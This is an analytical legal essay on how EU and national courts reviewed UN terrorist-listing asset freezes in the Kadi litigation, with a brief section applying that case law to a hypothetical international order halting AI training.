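# Judicial Review of Binding International Decisions in Domestic Courts after Kadi, and What It Means for International Orders to Halt AI Training

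## How does a binding international decision reach a national court?

Some international bodies can make decisions that states must carry out even if they disagree. The best known is the UN Security Council, which since 1999 has ordered states to freeze the assets of named people and companies that it associates with terrorism. Those listed cannot challenge the decision in a UN court, so some have asked courts in their own countries or in Europe for judicial review, in which a court examines whether a public authority's act is lawful. The leading cases concern Yassin Abdullah Kadi, a Saudi businessman whose assets the EU froze because the UN had listed him. In litigation that ran from 2001 to 2013, the EU courts twice struck down the EU measures against him. This case law would also matter if states ever gave an international body the power to halt AI training, because a developer whose project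 was halted would probably go to court too.

### Decisions and recommendations

The UN's political organs mostly make recommendations. Under the Charter of the United Nations, the General Assembly, where every member state has a vote, may discuss almost any matter within the Charter's scope and make recommendations, which states can ignore without breaking the law. The Security Council can also make recommendations, but it can make decisions too, which UN members "agree to accept and carry out" under Article 25. The Council's fifteen members can therefore bind all the other members. Outside procedural matters, a decision needs nine votes and no veto from China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom or the United States.

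Sanctions rest on Chapter VII of the Charter. The Council first determines under Article 39 that a threat to the peace, a breach of the peace or an act of aggression exists. Article 41 then allows it to choose measures short of armed force and to call on members to apply them. The article's examples, such as cutting economic relations and severing diplomatic ties, apply to whole countries and don't include freezing one person's bank account, but the list is open-ended. Article 48 requires members to carry out these decisions "directly and through their action in the appropriate international agencies". The reference to agencies matters for EU member states, which have given the EU powers over trade and movements of capital and so carry out asset freezes largely through it, even though the EU is not itself a UN member.

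Under Article 103 of the UN Charter, a state's Charter obligations prevail over conflicting obligations under any other international agreement. A state therefore cannot cite a trade treaty as a reason not to freeze an account that the Security Council has ordered frozen. The article does not mention national constitutions, and much of the later litigation arose from that omission.

Whether a Security Council resolution is binding is sometimes open to argument. The main authority is the International Court of Justice's opinion on South Africa's refusal to leave Namibia, *Namibia (S.W. Africa) (Advisory Opinion)* (1971). The Court rejected the view that Article 25 of the UN Charter covers only enforcement measures under Chapter VII. It held that whether a resolution binds depends on its wording, the discussions that led to it, the Charter provisions the Council invoked and the surrounding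 circumstances. A resolution that meets this test binds every UN member, including Council members that voted against it and states not on the Council. The judges split eleven to four on what this required member states to do in Namibia's case. Terrorist sanctions seldom raise the question of whether a resolution binds, because the Council expressly invokes Chapter VII.

A deeper objection is that a decision outside the Council's powers might not bind at all, because members agreed to carry out decisions taken "in accordance with the present Charter". Martin Scheinin, then the UN's special rapporteur on human rights and counter-terrorism, argued along these lines in his 2010 foreword to Sullivan and Hayes's report *Blacklisted*. In his view, terrorism, however atrocious, is not in general a permanent threat to the peace under Article 39, so the Council exceeds its powers by keeping a permanent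 worldwide list of individuals. No court has a general power to rule on that argument, and states still treat listings as binding.

### From a state's duty to a bank's duty

The UN Charter creates duties for states. A bank in Manchester or Rotterdam has no legal duty to carry out a Security Council decision until a domestic rule requires it to, and constitutions differ on where that rule comes from.

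The United Kingdom is near one end of the range, because its courts require legislation before they will apply a treaty obligation against anyone. Ministers can enter into a treaty without an Act of Parliament, so if treaties changed people's rights automatically, ministers could legislate alone. For UN sanctions, Parliament passed the United Nations Act 1946, which lets the government give effect to the Security Council's decisions by order. These orders are valid only if the Act authorises them. In 2010 the UK Supreme Court quashed some of them because the Act did not authorise the government to override fundamental rights such as access to a court (Tzanakopoulos 2013, *Falling Short*).

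The Netherlands takes nearly the opposite approach. Its constitution accepts treaties and decisions of international institutions as domestic law once the government has published them, provided their content can bind everyone. Lawyers call the Dutch system monist and the British system dualist. But a decision may leave too much open to meet the Dutch condition. A resolution that tells all states to freeze certain funds, for example, doesn't settle which office supervises the banks, who grants exceptions for rent and food, or what the penalty is for a breach. So even a monist state usually legislates to fill in those details. American courts ask a related question when they decide whether a treaty is self-executing, meaning that they can apply it without further legislation.

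An EU regulation applies directly in every member state, so a single regulation can give an international decision effect in all of them at once. Courts review the implementing measure, which is the domestic or EU act that gives the decision effect on people and companies.

### One listing, from New York to a bank account

On 26 March 2026 the UN added an Iraqi national, Abd El Hamid Salim Ibrahim Brukan al-Khatouni, to its list of people associated with ISIL or Al-Qaida. The Security Council's notice, *Security Council ISIL (Da'esh) and Al-Qaida Sanctions Committee Adds One Entry* (2026), cites a 2024 resolution adopted under Chapter VII of the UN Charter as the basis for an asset freeze, a travel ban and an arms embargo.

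A listing starts when a state proposes a name. The UN Security Council's *Guidelines of the Committee for the Conduct of Its Work* (2023) set out the procedure. The proposing state files a statement of case explaining what links the person to ISIL or Al-Qaida and whether the evidence comes from intelligence, police work, court records or open sources. It needs no criminal charge or conviction, because the sanctions are meant to prevent rather than punish. It may mark parts of the statement as confidential and ask the UN to keep its identity secret. A listed person who knew which government had proposed the name could in principle sue it in its own courts. A suit in another country's courts would face the obstacle of state immunity.

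The proposal then goes to the sanctions committee, on which all fifteen Council members sit. The committee decides by consensus, mostly on paper. Members have ten full working days to object, and silence counts as agreement. A member that wants more time can place a hold, which in most cases becomes an approval after about six months unless the member turns it into an objection. On the day of the listing, the committee publishes a short summary of the reasons for it. Sullivan and Hayes, who want the lists abolished, wrote that in 2010, when members had five days to object, the committee adopted states' proposals with little or no discussion. They counted 443 names at the end of July 2010 on what was then a joint list for Al-Qaida and the Taliban. The meetings are still closed, and the listed person has no part in them.

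Nobody can sue the committee, because it is an organ of the UN, but a person can challenge a member government's own vote in that country's courts. Hani Youssef, an Egyptian living in Britain, sued over the Foreign Secretary's decision to lift a British hold on his listing, which let it through. The UK Supreme Court rejected his case on the merits in 2016.

The next step is the implementing measure, which in the EU is governed by the Council of the European Union's *Council Regulation (EC) No 881/2002* (2002), as amended. Once the sanctions committee has supplied its reasons, the European Commission, the EU's executive, "shall" add the person to the EU list, and it sends him those reasons only afterwards. For al-Khatouni and a second Iraqi listed with him, this took six days. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/819* (2026), the 355th amendment of the 2002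 regulation, is dated 1 April, took effect on publication, and runs to two pages with the annex. At this stage the listed person can bring an action against the Commission before the EU courts, normally within two months.

Suppose that he held an account in Frankfurt. The bank checks its customers against the EU list and freezes his account, blocking any transfer, use of or access to the money. He could sue the bank in a German court, but the bank would answer that the regulation left it no choice, and EU law protects those who freeze funds in good faith unless they were negligent. The suit could still get the regulation reviewed. A national court cannot declare an EU regulation invalid, so if it doubts the regulation, it must refer the question to the Court of Justice in Luxembourg. Breitler (2025) notes that in a case about the Russian oil company Rosneft, that court accepted that such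 references, as well as direct actions, can be used to test EU sanctions.

### Why nobody sues the UN

Article 105 of the Charter gives the UN, in the territory of each member, the immunities it needs for its purposes. A 1946 convention specifies that the organisation is immune from every form of legal process unless it waives immunity in a particular case. The usual justification is that the courts of a single host state could otherwise influence an organisation that belongs to all its members.

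Litigation over Srebrenica showed how far the UN's immunity extends. In July 1995 Bosnian Serb forces overran the town, which the UN had declared a safe area and Dutch peacekeepers were guarding, and murdered some 8,000 Muslim men and boys. In 2007 an association of relatives, the Mothers of Srebrenica, sued the Netherlands and the UN in The Hague. They argued that immunity could not apply when a claim concerned a failure to prevent genocide and no other court would hear it. The Dutch courts rejected this argument at every level, ending with the Supreme Court in 2012, and the European Court of Human Rights dismissed the relatives' complaint in 2013. It accepted that they had no other forum in which to sue the UN, but held that this alone did not make the immunity unlawful.

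The Srebrenica ruling was harsh in light of the same court's 1999 decision in *Waite and Kennedy*, a case about staff at the European Space Agency. The court upheld immunity in that case partly because the workers had a reasonable alternative way to pursue their claims. After the Srebrenica ruling, it is difficult to imagine a claim over a Security Council operation that would overcome the UN's immunity.

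The claim against the Netherlands continued without the UN. In 2019 the Dutch Supreme Court held the state liable for ten per cent of the losses suffered by relatives of about 350 men whom Dutch troops had sent away from the troops' compound.

People on sanctions lists challenge the domestic measure under domestic law and leave the UN decision formally untouched, which Tzanakopoulos calls a collateral challenge. Courts that accept these cases reason that the UN Charter requires states to freeze the funds but lets each state choose how, so a court may review the chosen method like any other public act. Tzanakopoulos considers this reasoning a pretence. If the UN decision fixes whose assets must be frozen, a court that cancels a freeze prevents the required result, and the state breaches Article 25 of the Charter even if the court reviewed only the method. He seems right about the consequence,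 since a challenger who wins at home stays on the UN list, and the government must then choose between obeying its own courts and obeying the Security Council.

### Luxembourg, Strasbourg and the national courts

The EU has two courts, both in Luxembourg. The General Court hears most actions by individuals and companies against EU institutions. The Court of Justice hears appeals from the General Court and answers questions from national courts. Both apply EU law, including the EU's charter of fundamental rights. Their power over foreign policy is limited, but a treaty provision, *Article 275* (EUR-Lex, 2016), lets them review the legality of Council decisions that impose sanctions on people or companies.

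The European Court of Human Rights in Strasbourg is part of the Council of Europe, which is separate from the EU and has 46 member states. It applies the European Convention on Human Rights. People bring complaints against a state, usually after losing in that state's courts. The court can find a violation and award compensation, but only the state can cancel a freeze. Its judgments apply to more countries than those of the EU court in Luxembourg. When it ruled against Switzerland over a UN listing in 2012, Tzanakopoulos pointed out that the reasoning covered almost a quarter of the UN's members.

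National courts handle everything else, and they can quash their own government's orders. In countries outside the EU, such as the United Kingdom and Canada, they are the main place to contest a listing.

Claimants in Luxembourg usually seek annulment, a ruling that the measure is void, normally from the day it was adopted, though the judges may keep its effects in place while the institution corrects the fault. Because a case can take years and does not by itself suspend the measure, claimants also ask for interim relief, a temporary order that suspends the measure until judgment. They must show an arguable case and a risk of serious harm that a later win could not undo, and the court weighs that harm against the public interest. Under the proportionality test, which European judges apply to many restrictions on rights, the measure must be capable of achieving a legitimate aim, go no further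 than the aim requires, and not burden the affected person more than the aim justifies.

### Halt findings

A halt finding would be an international body's decision that AI development has reached a capability trigger (an agreed level of AI capability at which a restriction is to apply) and that specified training must stop. As of October 2026, no international body was known to hold this power, so any account of how courts would treat a halt finding has to be inferred from decided cases and published proposals. A halt finding would closely resemble a sanctions listing. States would owe the duty, but the burden would fall on a private company that was not a party to the agreement. A national or EU measure would have to turn the finding into an order to the developer, or to the data centre that rents it computing power, which would be in the same position as a bank ordered to freeze a listed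 person's funds. The order would be preventive, with no need to prove wrongdoing, and part of the evidence would probably be confidential. If the body had immunity like the UN's, the developer would have to challenge the implementing measure, as Kadi did. The finding's rank in international law would depend on who issued it. A finding by a body under a separate treaty would not have priority under Article 103 unless the Security Council made compliance a Charter obligation.

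## Why did the EU courts review a measure that the Security Council had ordered?

The sanctions committee listed Yassin Abdullah Kadi on 17 October 2001, five weeks after the attacks of 11 September. The entry gave his name, two variants of it and his home city, Jeddah. Two days later the European Commission copied it into the annex of an EU regulation, and from 20 October anyone in the EU who held money for him had to freeze it. On 9 November the committee listed the Al Barakaat International Foundation, based in Stockholm, and the Commission added it to the annex three days later. The Council of the EU, which had made the underlying regulation, never told either of them the evidence against them.

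Getting off the list was hard. As Finlay recounts in *Between a Rock and a Hard Place* (2010), the committee originally accepted a proposed name unless a member objected within 48 hours, and it had no formal delisting procedure until November 2002. Even then, a listed person could only ask his own government to raise the case, and every committee member had to agree to remove him. People whose government was willing to help had a better chance. Three listed men of Somali origin living in Sweden sued alongside Al Barakaat. Sweden negotiated the removal of two of them in August 2002, the third came off the list in 2006, and all three dropped their cases.

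Kadi sued in Luxembourg on 18 December 2001. He complained that nobody had heard his side, that the freeze interfered disproportionately with his property, and that he had no effective judicial review. In May 2002 the EU Council replaced the original regulation with Regulation 881/2002, and he redirected his claim against that. The EU Council and the Commission, backed by the United Kingdom, replied that they had had no choice. They said a hearing would have changed nothing, because they could neither investigate a listed person nor remove a name from the list. The Commission added that the EU would have to carry out the freeze even if it breached Kadi's rights, and that if he was innocent, he could try to persuade Saudi Arabia to raise his case at the UN.

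### The 2005 judgment

The Court of First Instance, now the General Court, dismissed the case on 21 September 2005. Sanctions regulations were then acts of the European Community, a separate legal body that the EU absorbed in 2009, so the judges referred to what is now EU law as Community law.

In *Kadi v Council and Commission* (2005), the Court of First Instance started from the member states' duties under the UN Charter. It held that these duties prevail over their domestic law and over every other treaty, including the one that founded the Community. That treaty had a clause protecting agreements that member states had made before 1958. Five of the six founders already belonged to the UN by then, and the court held that West Germany, which joined only in 1973, had accepted the Charter's obligations in 1954. Member states therefore had to set aside any rule of Community law, however basic,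 that stopped them from carrying out a Security Council decision.

The Community was not a UN member, so the Charter did not bind it directly. The court held that the Community was bound through its founding treaty. States cannot escape their existing duties by making a new treaty among themselves, and they cannot transfer more power than they have. When the member states gave the Community the power to impose sanctions, they also gave it the duty to use that power as the Security Council required.

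The EU institutions had no discretion over whom to list, so annulling the regulation for breach of fundamental rights would amount to ruling that the Security Council's resolution breached those rights. The judges therefore held that they had "no authority to call in question, even indirectly," the lawfulness of such a resolution under Community law.

The court allowed one exception, for jus cogens, the small body of international rules from which no state may depart, such as the bans on genocide and slavery. A treaty that conflicts with one of them is void. The court reasoned that these rules also bind the UN, so a resolution that broke one, "however improbable that may be", would bind nobody. It could therefore check a resolution against jus cogens, though only in highly exceptional cases.

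Kadi's case failed that test on every point. The court held that jus cogens could at most forbid arbitrary deprivation of property. It found that the freeze was not arbitrary, because it served the fight against terrorism, was temporary and left him the owner of his money. The Security Council also reviewed the sanctions periodically, and Kadi could petition the committee through a government. By 2003 national authorities could release funds for food, rent, medicine and legal fees unless the committee objected within 48 hours. The court accepted the institutions' argument that a hearing was pointless if it could not change the outcome. It also accepted that the committee could withhold the evidence for reasons of international security.

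The judges acknowledged that they had no power to check the facts behind Kadi's listing and that no international court existed to do so. To that extent, there was "no judicial remedy available to the applicant". They held that this gap did not breach jus cogens, because Kadi's interest in a hearing on the merits could not outweigh the interest in maintaining international peace.

On appeal, both sides attacked the jus cogens exception. Kadi called it incoherent, arguing that if resolutions were immune from review, the immunity should have no exceptions. France, the Netherlands, the United Kingdom and the Commission argued that the rights to property and a fair hearing could not be jus cogens, because the law allows limits on both. The United Kingdom cross-appealed to have the exception removed from the judgment. The governments had a good point about what counts as jus cogens. An asset freeze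 will almost never violate an absolute rule, so the exception gave Kadi practically nothing. But it also meant that a regional court had claimed the power to declare a Security Council resolution void, which goes further than claiming the power to review an EU regulation.

### The reversal in 2008

Miguel Poiares Maduro, the advocate general (a member of the court who gives an independent opinion before the judges decide), recommended in January 2008 that the Court of Justice annul the freeze. In a passage Finlay quotes, he wrote that a claim of necessity for international peace "cannot operate so as to silence the general principles of Community law". The thirteen judges reached the same result on 3 September 2008. NYU Law School's *Hauser Globalization Colloquium Fall 2008* (2008) circulated the full judgment for a panel discussion two weeks later.

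The judges first had to decide whether the Community had any power to freeze individuals' assets. The treaty articles on sanctions mentioned only relations with third countries, and after the Taliban fell, people accused of links to Al-Qaeda had no connection with any government. The court relied on a residual clause that let the Community act where it had an objective but no specific power. Tridimas (2009), in *Terrorism and the ECJ*, calls this use of the clause a "revolving door", because the court ruled that the clause could not serve foreign policy aims, then allowed those aims anyway by treating the efficient use of Community instruments as an aim in itself. His criticism is persuasive, but the treaties have expressly allowed sanctions on individuals since 2009. If the court had found no power, the whole sanctions list would have had no legal basis in the EU, and the judges would not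 have reached the question of rights.

The court reasoned that Community acts were lawful only if they respected fundamental rights. The Community was based on the rule of law, so neither member states nor institutions could avoid review of whether their acts complied with the founding treaty. An international agreement could not change this, because it could not alter the powers laid down in the treaties or the autonomy of the legal system they had created. Autonomy means that EU law itself determines which rules are valid within it, as a national constitution does. The court had held most of this before, but it had not applied it to a measure whose targets the Security Council had chosen.

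According to the official summary, *Yassin Abdullah Kadi and Al Barakaat International Foundation v Council*, EU judges may not review a Security Council resolution, even for compliance with jus cogens, but they must review the EU measure that carries it out. If they annul that measure, the resolution keeps its priority in international law. The court had a precedent from 1998, when it annulled an EU Council decision approving an international agreement because the decision breached the principle of non-discrimination.

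**International law does not forbid the review.** The court accepted that the Community had to respect international law and give special weight to the Security Council's responsibility for peace, including its power to determine who poses a threat. But UN members are free to choose how to implement a resolution in their own legal systems, and the judges concluded that the Charter did not rule out judicial review of the measure chosen.

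This is the weakest step, and Tzanakopoulos calls it a pretence. It does support the narrower conclusion that states could offer their own remedy even without a UN court, and that the EU Council could have kept the freeze in place while telling Kadi the reasons for it and listening to his reply. This is close to one of Kadi's own arguments.

**The EU treaties do not grant an exemption either.** The governments relied on the clause protecting earlier agreements and on another allowing national measures to maintain international peace. The court agreed that such clauses could justify departures from ordinary rules, such as those on trade, but not from liberty, democracy and human rights, which were the foundations of the Union. It added that if the UN Charter were an agreement binding on the Community, it would rank above regulations but below the treaties and the general principles that include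 fundamental rights.

The governments also cited *Behrami and Saramati* (2007), in which the European Court of Human Rights declined to hear complaints about the conduct of international missions in Kosovo. The Court of Justice answered that those cases concerned acts attributable to the UN and performed outside the territory of the states being sued, whereas the regulation was made in Brussels. This answer is convincing because the Strasbourg court had itself drawn a similar distinction between UN operations and a state's own measures on its own territory.

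**The UN's procedure did not replace a court.** The Commission urged the judges not to intervene as long as the UN offered an acceptable hearing. By 2008 a listed person could send a delisting request directly to the UN's Focal Point. The court noted that this reform came after the regulation, and held that it would not have been enough anyway because the procedure was still "in essence diplomatic and intergovernmental". The committee decided by consensus, so every member had a veto. The applicant could not take part or send a representative, and only his government could submit observations. The committee did not have to disclose its reasons or evidence for listing him, or explain why it refused to remove him. The judges did not say how much better a UN procedure would have to be, or whether any improvement could persuade them not to intervene.

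In *The Court Annuls the Council Regulation Freezing Mr Kadi and Al Barakaat's Funds* (2008), the Court of Justice of the European Communities wrote that the EU courts must ensure "in principle the full review" of all Community acts for compliance with fundamental rights, including acts that implement Security Council resolutions. The Court therefore did not need to decide the question of jus cogens or the United Kingdom's cross-appeal on it.

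### The breaches, and what the court allowed

The Court of Justice could have sent the case back, but it decided the remaining claims itself. It held that the EU Council had "patently" failed to respect the rights of the defence.

The EU Council did not have to give Kadi reasons or a hearing before it first froze his funds, because warning would have let him move the money. Security concerns or international relations could also justify keeping some material from him afterwards. But invoking national security did not exempt the case from judicial review. The judges had to find techniques that protected sensitive sources and still gave the person a fair measure of procedural justice. They cited the Strasbourg court's 1996 judgment in *Chahal* but did not specify a technique.

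When the authority first listed someone, it had to communicate its grounds, as far as possible, either at that time or as soon as possible afterwards. The person needed the grounds to prepare a defence and decide whether to sue, and the judges needed them to review the decision. The regulation contained no procedure for communicating them, and in almost seven years the EU Council had given Kadi and Al Barakaat no evidence. The Council could have corrected this during the litigation, but it produced no evidence because it maintained that the court had no right to examine it. The judges said that they therefore could not review the decision. The failure to disclose the evidence violated both the right to a hearing and the right to an effective remedy.

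The court's ruling on property, which it made only in Kadi's case, partly favoured the EU Council. The court accepted that a freeze was a temporary precaution and that the fight against terrorism could justify serious harm, even to people with no responsibility for terrorism. It noted the exemptions for basic living costs and the opportunity to petition the committee. Freezing the assets of people named by the UN could therefore be justified in principle, but the procedure made this freeze unlawful. The right to property includes a reasonable opportunity to put one's case to the authorities, and Kadi had had none, although the restriction was severe and had lasted since October 2001.

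The judges had no evidence on which to decide whether Kadi was innocent or whether the committee had been wrong to list him, so they ruled on neither question. A government that had disclosed a usable case against him might have won. The later litigation, which ended in 2013, was about how strong that case had to be.

### Why the freeze stayed in force for three months

Immediate annulment would have allowed Kadi and Al Barakaat to withdraw their money before the EU could adopt a new measure, leaving nothing to freeze. The court also pointed out that it had annulled the regulation because of how it was adopted, so the freeze might still prove justified on the merits. It therefore left the regulation in effect for up to three months from the judgment, until early December 2008. It kept the period short because of the burden on the two applicants.

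The delay also eased the conflict with the UN. The UN still required EU member states to freeze Kadi's money, so releasing it immediately would have put them in breach on the day of the judgment. The Commission listed Kadi again before the three months ran out, so his money stayed frozen even though he had won the central point of principle.

### Did the court put EU law above the UN Charter?

Most commentators welcomed the judgment. Its best-known critic, the legal scholar Gráinne de Búrca, argued in *The European Court of Justice and the International Legal Order after Kadi* (2009) that it departed sharply from the EU's traditional embrace of international law. She likened it to *Medellín v. Texas*, in which the US Supreme Court had held earlier in 2008 that a judgment of the International Court of Justice was not enforceable in American courts without legislation. She worried about the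 message *Kadi* sent to other courts that might have to enforce Security Council resolutions, and thought the EU was risking its image as distinctively committed to international law.

The judges accepted that the resolution kept its priority over other international agreements, so the charge that they overrode Article 103 is not quite right. The dispute is about whether the EU's founding treaty is such an agreement. The Court of First Instance thought it was, and told member states to set Community law aside. The Court of Justice treated the treaty as a constitution, which would put it outside the article.

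This is awkward because states created the EU by treaty, and Article 103 would achieve little if governments could sign a treaty, call it a constitution and then carry out their UN duties through it. A defender can answer that a court set up by a treaty has only the powers the treaty gives it, and must apply the treaty's own conditions of validity. *The increasing role of the European Court of Justice in protecting fundamental rights and freedoms* (2023) reports that the EU lawyer Piet Eeckhout similarly found it hard to see what effect Article 103 could have in the constitutional debate of an autonomous legal order. On this view, Article 103 binds the member states in their dealings with other countries but does not determine which EU regulations are valid. Fikfak (2013), in *Kadi and the Role of the Court of Justice*, likewise compares the court's review to that of domestic courts faced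 with similar international measures.

A more practical defence is that if the EU courts had declined to review Kadi's freeze, no national court could have annulled it either. Member states would have removed judicial review simply by acting through the EU. Tridimas, who has reservations about the judgment and calls its approach to international law "sovereignist", adds that acting through the EU lets governments avoid awkward questions at home and blame someone else. He writes that in the EU's flawed system of governance "democracy finds solace in judicial review". This seems a strong argument for having some court review a freeze that a closed committee imposed without giving reasons.

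Finlay accepts that the UN's procedures were poor but still thinks review by national and regional courts is a mistake. She argues that sanctions against terrorism need to apply uniformly, and that each court that applies its own standards makes them less uniform. She also argues, correctly, that the judgment left EU states caught between two sets of obligations. If no EU measure had replaced the annulled one, the UN would still have required Sweden or Germany to freeze the assets, but a national freeze adopted without evidence would probably have failed in court as well. The three-month delay prevented this conflict in 2008, but a delay only postpones the choice between the two duties if the authorities can't produce a better case.

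The value of uniform sanctions has to be weighed against the reforms that pressure from courts can help bring about. In December 2008 the sanctions committee's chair told the Security Council that its sanctions regimes were "increasingly under pressure" over whether their procedures for listing and delisting were fair and clear, and a year later the Council created the Ombudsperson. Parliamentarians at the Council of Europe had condemned the procedures in 2007, before the judgment, so courts were not the only source of that pressure. Even so, a unanimous wish for uniform sanctions had not led to independent review of delisting requests in the first ten years of the regime.

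De Búrca's worry about imitation is harder to dismiss. The 2008 judges relied on the autonomy of EU law, and a court elsewhere, with weaker protections for individuals, could use the same argument to resist a resolution for reasons unrelated to rights. The judges could instead have built on a concession by the Commission that a resolution adopted in breach of human rights might exceed the Security Council's powers, because Article 24 of the Charter requires the Council to respect the UN's own purposes. The Commission argued that the court could intervene only if the breach was flagrant, which it denied in Kadi's case. A ruling on that basis would have rested on standards shared by all UN members and been harder to misuse. But it would have required a European court to pass judgment on the Security Council itself, which the judges refused to do.

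## What proof did the EU courts demand for a UN listing?

The 2008 judgment required the EU to give Kadi reasons and a hearing, but the judges did not say how well the EU had to prove those reasons. The Commission, which had three months to replace the annulled freeze, assumed that a proper procedure would be enough. The EU courts rejected that assumption in rulings in 2010 and 2013.

### The relisting of November 2008

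On 21 October 2008 the chair of the sanctions committee gave France's ambassador to the UN a summary of reasons for Kadi's listing and allowed France to pass it on. Kadi had been on the list for just over seven years. The Commission received the summary the next day, forwarded it to Kadi at once and told him it intended to keep him on the EU list. He had until 10 November to answer.

The European Court of Justice's *Judgment of the Court (Grand Chamber)* (2013) reproduces the six-paragraph summary. The committee alleged that a charity Kadi had helped found had joined Al-Qaeda, that he had hired an associate of Osama bin Laden to run its European offices, and that the charity had supported fighters in Bosnia. It also alleged that plotters might have met at a Sarajevo bank in which he held shares, and that companies he owned in Albania had passed money to extremists.

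Kadi disputed all of this. He enclosed documents showing that Switzerland, Turkey and Albania had dropped criminal inquiries into him, and he asked to see the evidence. The Commission had none to show him, because the committee had given it only the summary. The committee had listed him in 2001 at the request of the United States, days after the US Treasury put him on its own terrorism list.

The Commission adopted the new regulation on 28 November. It took effect on 3 December, exactly three months after the judgment, and was backdated to May 2002 so that the freeze had no gap. The Commission answered Kadi's comments on 8 December, ten days after it had decided against him. According to *Opinion of Advocate General Bot* (2013), the Commission told Kadi that the 2008 judgment did not oblige it to disclose anything more. It argued that a preventive freeze needed only reasonable grounds to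 suspect someone, and that the dropped investigations did not matter because criminal cases have a different standard of proof.

### The General Court demands the evidence

Kadi sued again in February 2009, and the General Court of the European Union annulled the new regulation on 30 September 2010. The judges had to apply the 2008 judgment, but they conceded that criticisms of it were "not without foundation" and left it to the Court of Justice to reconsider them, according to the court's press release, *The General Court annuls the regulation freezing Yassin Abdullah Kadi’s funds* (2010).

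The Commission wanted the judges to check only whether Kadi had received a hearing and whether the Commission's assessment of his comments was unreasonable or manifestly wrong. The General Court called this a "simulacrum" of review. It held that as long as the UN's re-examination procedure clearly failed to offer effective judicial protection, EU judges had to indirectly review the UN sanctions committee's assessments and the underlying evidence.

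It took this standard from cases about the EU's own terrorist list, which the EU keeps under a 2001 resolution that leaves each state to decide whom to name. In a 2006 case brought by an Iranian opposition group, the People's Mojahedin Organization of Iran, the General Court had held that judges must check whether the evidence for such a listing is accurate, reliable and consistent, even if it is secret. The governments objected that the EU chooses the names on its own list and can see the evidence for them, but can do neither for the UN list. Kadi argued that he needed more protection from the EU courts, because people on the EU's own list had usually had some protection in a national procedure first and he had had none.

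The General Court found that the Commission had respected Kadi's rights only in a formal and superficial sense. The Commission had regarded itself as bound by the committee and had never considered disagreeing with it. It had also refused him the evidence without weighing his interests against the need for secrecy. The judges held that the allegations were too vague to answer, such as the claim that planning sessions "may have" taken place at a bank. They doubted that a freeze could still count as a temporary precaution after nearly ten years.

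The ruling did not release Kadi's money, because the General Court's annulment of a regulation takes effect only once the time for an appeal has passed or the appeal has failed. The Commission, the EU Council and the United Kingdom all appealed in December 2010, and thirteen other member states supported them. Piet Eeckhout was on Kadi's legal team, which is relevant when weighing his doubts about the reach of Article 103. The freeze stayed in force until the sanctions committee itself delisted Kadi on 5 October 2012, after a report by the UN's Ombudsperson, who reviews delisting requests. The Court of Justice heard the appeals eleven days later.

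The case was not moot, because a finding that the listing had been unlawful would erase it retroactively and might help restore Kadi's reputation. The appeal also gave the governments a chance to limit what they would have to prove about everyone else on the list.

### The argument for a lighter review

Yves Bot, the advocate general, advised the Court of Justice to side with the governments. He wrote that EU measures carrying out UN listings should stay open to review and that the question was how closely judges should look. He did not want to return to the 2005 judgment.

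Bot began with the wording of the 2008 judgment, in which the court had promised "in principle the full review". He argued that the French phrase *en principe* allows exceptions, whereas *par principe* would have meant review without any. The choice of preposition seems weak support for his reading.

His main argument was that UN members had given the Security Council the power to decide who threatens the peace, and that a listing is partly a political act because it reflects strategic judgments about which organisations to weaken and where. If EU judges reassessed the evidence, the Commission would become a review body for the sanctions committee and the EU courts would become its court of appeal. He also thought that prevention has to reach people at the edges of a network, well before anyone can prove a specific crime.

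Bot then relied on the UN's reforms. The Ombudsperson now gathered information from states, discussed it with the listed person and reported to the committee, so Bot thought the procedure was no longer purely diplomatic. The 2008 judgment had helped to bring about these reforms, and he found it paradoxical that the court should ignore them.

He therefore proposed two levels of review. On procedure, judges would strictly check whether the person had received specific reasons and had been able to comment, and whether the Commission had properly considered those comments. On substance, they would presume that the committee had the facts right and intervene only for a manifest error. The Commission would not have to obtain the committee's evidence.

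This proposal is weak because a fair procedure is of little use if nobody in it can test the allegations. The Commission had no evidence beyond the summary, so it could only compare a detailed denial with the original accusation. Applying his own standard, Bot found no manifest error in the summary and recommended dismissing Kadi's case, five months after the UN had removed Kadi from its list. The delisting makes a presumption in the committee's favour harder to accept, though it does not prove that the allegations were false in 2008.

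### The test of 18 July 2013

The Court of Justice rejected the appeals on 18 July 2013. It first refused the EU Council's request to reconsider the 2008 judgment, noting that it had already confirmed that judgment in 2009 for other people on the UN list and in 2011 for an Iranian bank. It then set out what the EU authority and the courts must each do.

The authority's duties come first:

1. It must disclose the evidence it has relied on, which means at least the UN's summary of reasons. For a first listing it may do this after the freeze. If it wants to keep someone on the list, it must do so before deciding.
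2. It must give the person a real opportunity to comment.
3. It must examine, carefully and impartially, whether the reasons are well founded in light of the comments and any evidence in the person's favour. If it needs more information, it can ask the sanctions committee and, through the committee, the state that proposed the name.
4. It must give individual, specific and concrete reasons for its decision, though it need not answer every point in detail.

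If the person sues, the judges check that the authority had the power to act, followed these steps, and gave sufficiently detailed and specific reasons. They must then establish that the decision has a "sufficiently solid factual basis". At least one reason that could justify the listing on its own must be substantiated, not merely convincing if true.

The authority bears the burden of proof, because the court held that a listed person should not have to prove a negative. Judges may ask the authority for evidence, including confidential evidence. It need not produce everything behind the UN's summary, but what it does produce must support the reasons. If it produces nothing, the judges rely on the summary, the person's reply and the authority's response to it, and disregard any reason that these do not support.

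An authority may want to show evidence to the judges but not to the listed person. The judges then decide whether the secrecy is justified. If it isn't, and the authority still refuses to disclose the evidence, the judges ignore that evidence. If the secrecy is justified, they look for a compromise, such as giving the person a summary, and consider whether the evidence deserves less weight because the person could not answer it.

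One good reason is enough to uphold a listing, even if the others fail, because the asset freeze is preventive. If every reason fails, the court annuls the measure. European Sanctions' *The ECJ's judgment in Kadi II* (2013), a post on a blog to which one of Kadi's barristers contributes, stresses that judges assess each reason only on the evidence disclosed to them.

The court accepted that a listing can rest on suspicion, so the EU does not need proof of a crime, but judges must be able to determine whether the suspicion is justified. The court did not say how likely an allegation has to be to be true. Its standard is stricter than Bot's search for manifest errors and may not be far from the "reasonable grounds" the Commission had proposed, but the Commission had no material from which anyone could tell whether its grounds were reasonable.

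### The five allegations against Kadi

The judges asked whether each allegation in the summary was specific enough to answer and, if it was, whether anything supported it.

**The Albanian companies.** This was the only allegation that failed for vagueness. The committee alleged that Kadi owned several firms in Albania that had passed money to extremists or put them in charge of the firms' funds, and that bin Laden had provided working capital for four or five of Kadi's companies there. It didn't name the companies or the extremists, or give any dates. Without those details, a person can't produce accounts or witnesses in response. Bot had cited the bin Laden part of this allegation as sufficiently precise.

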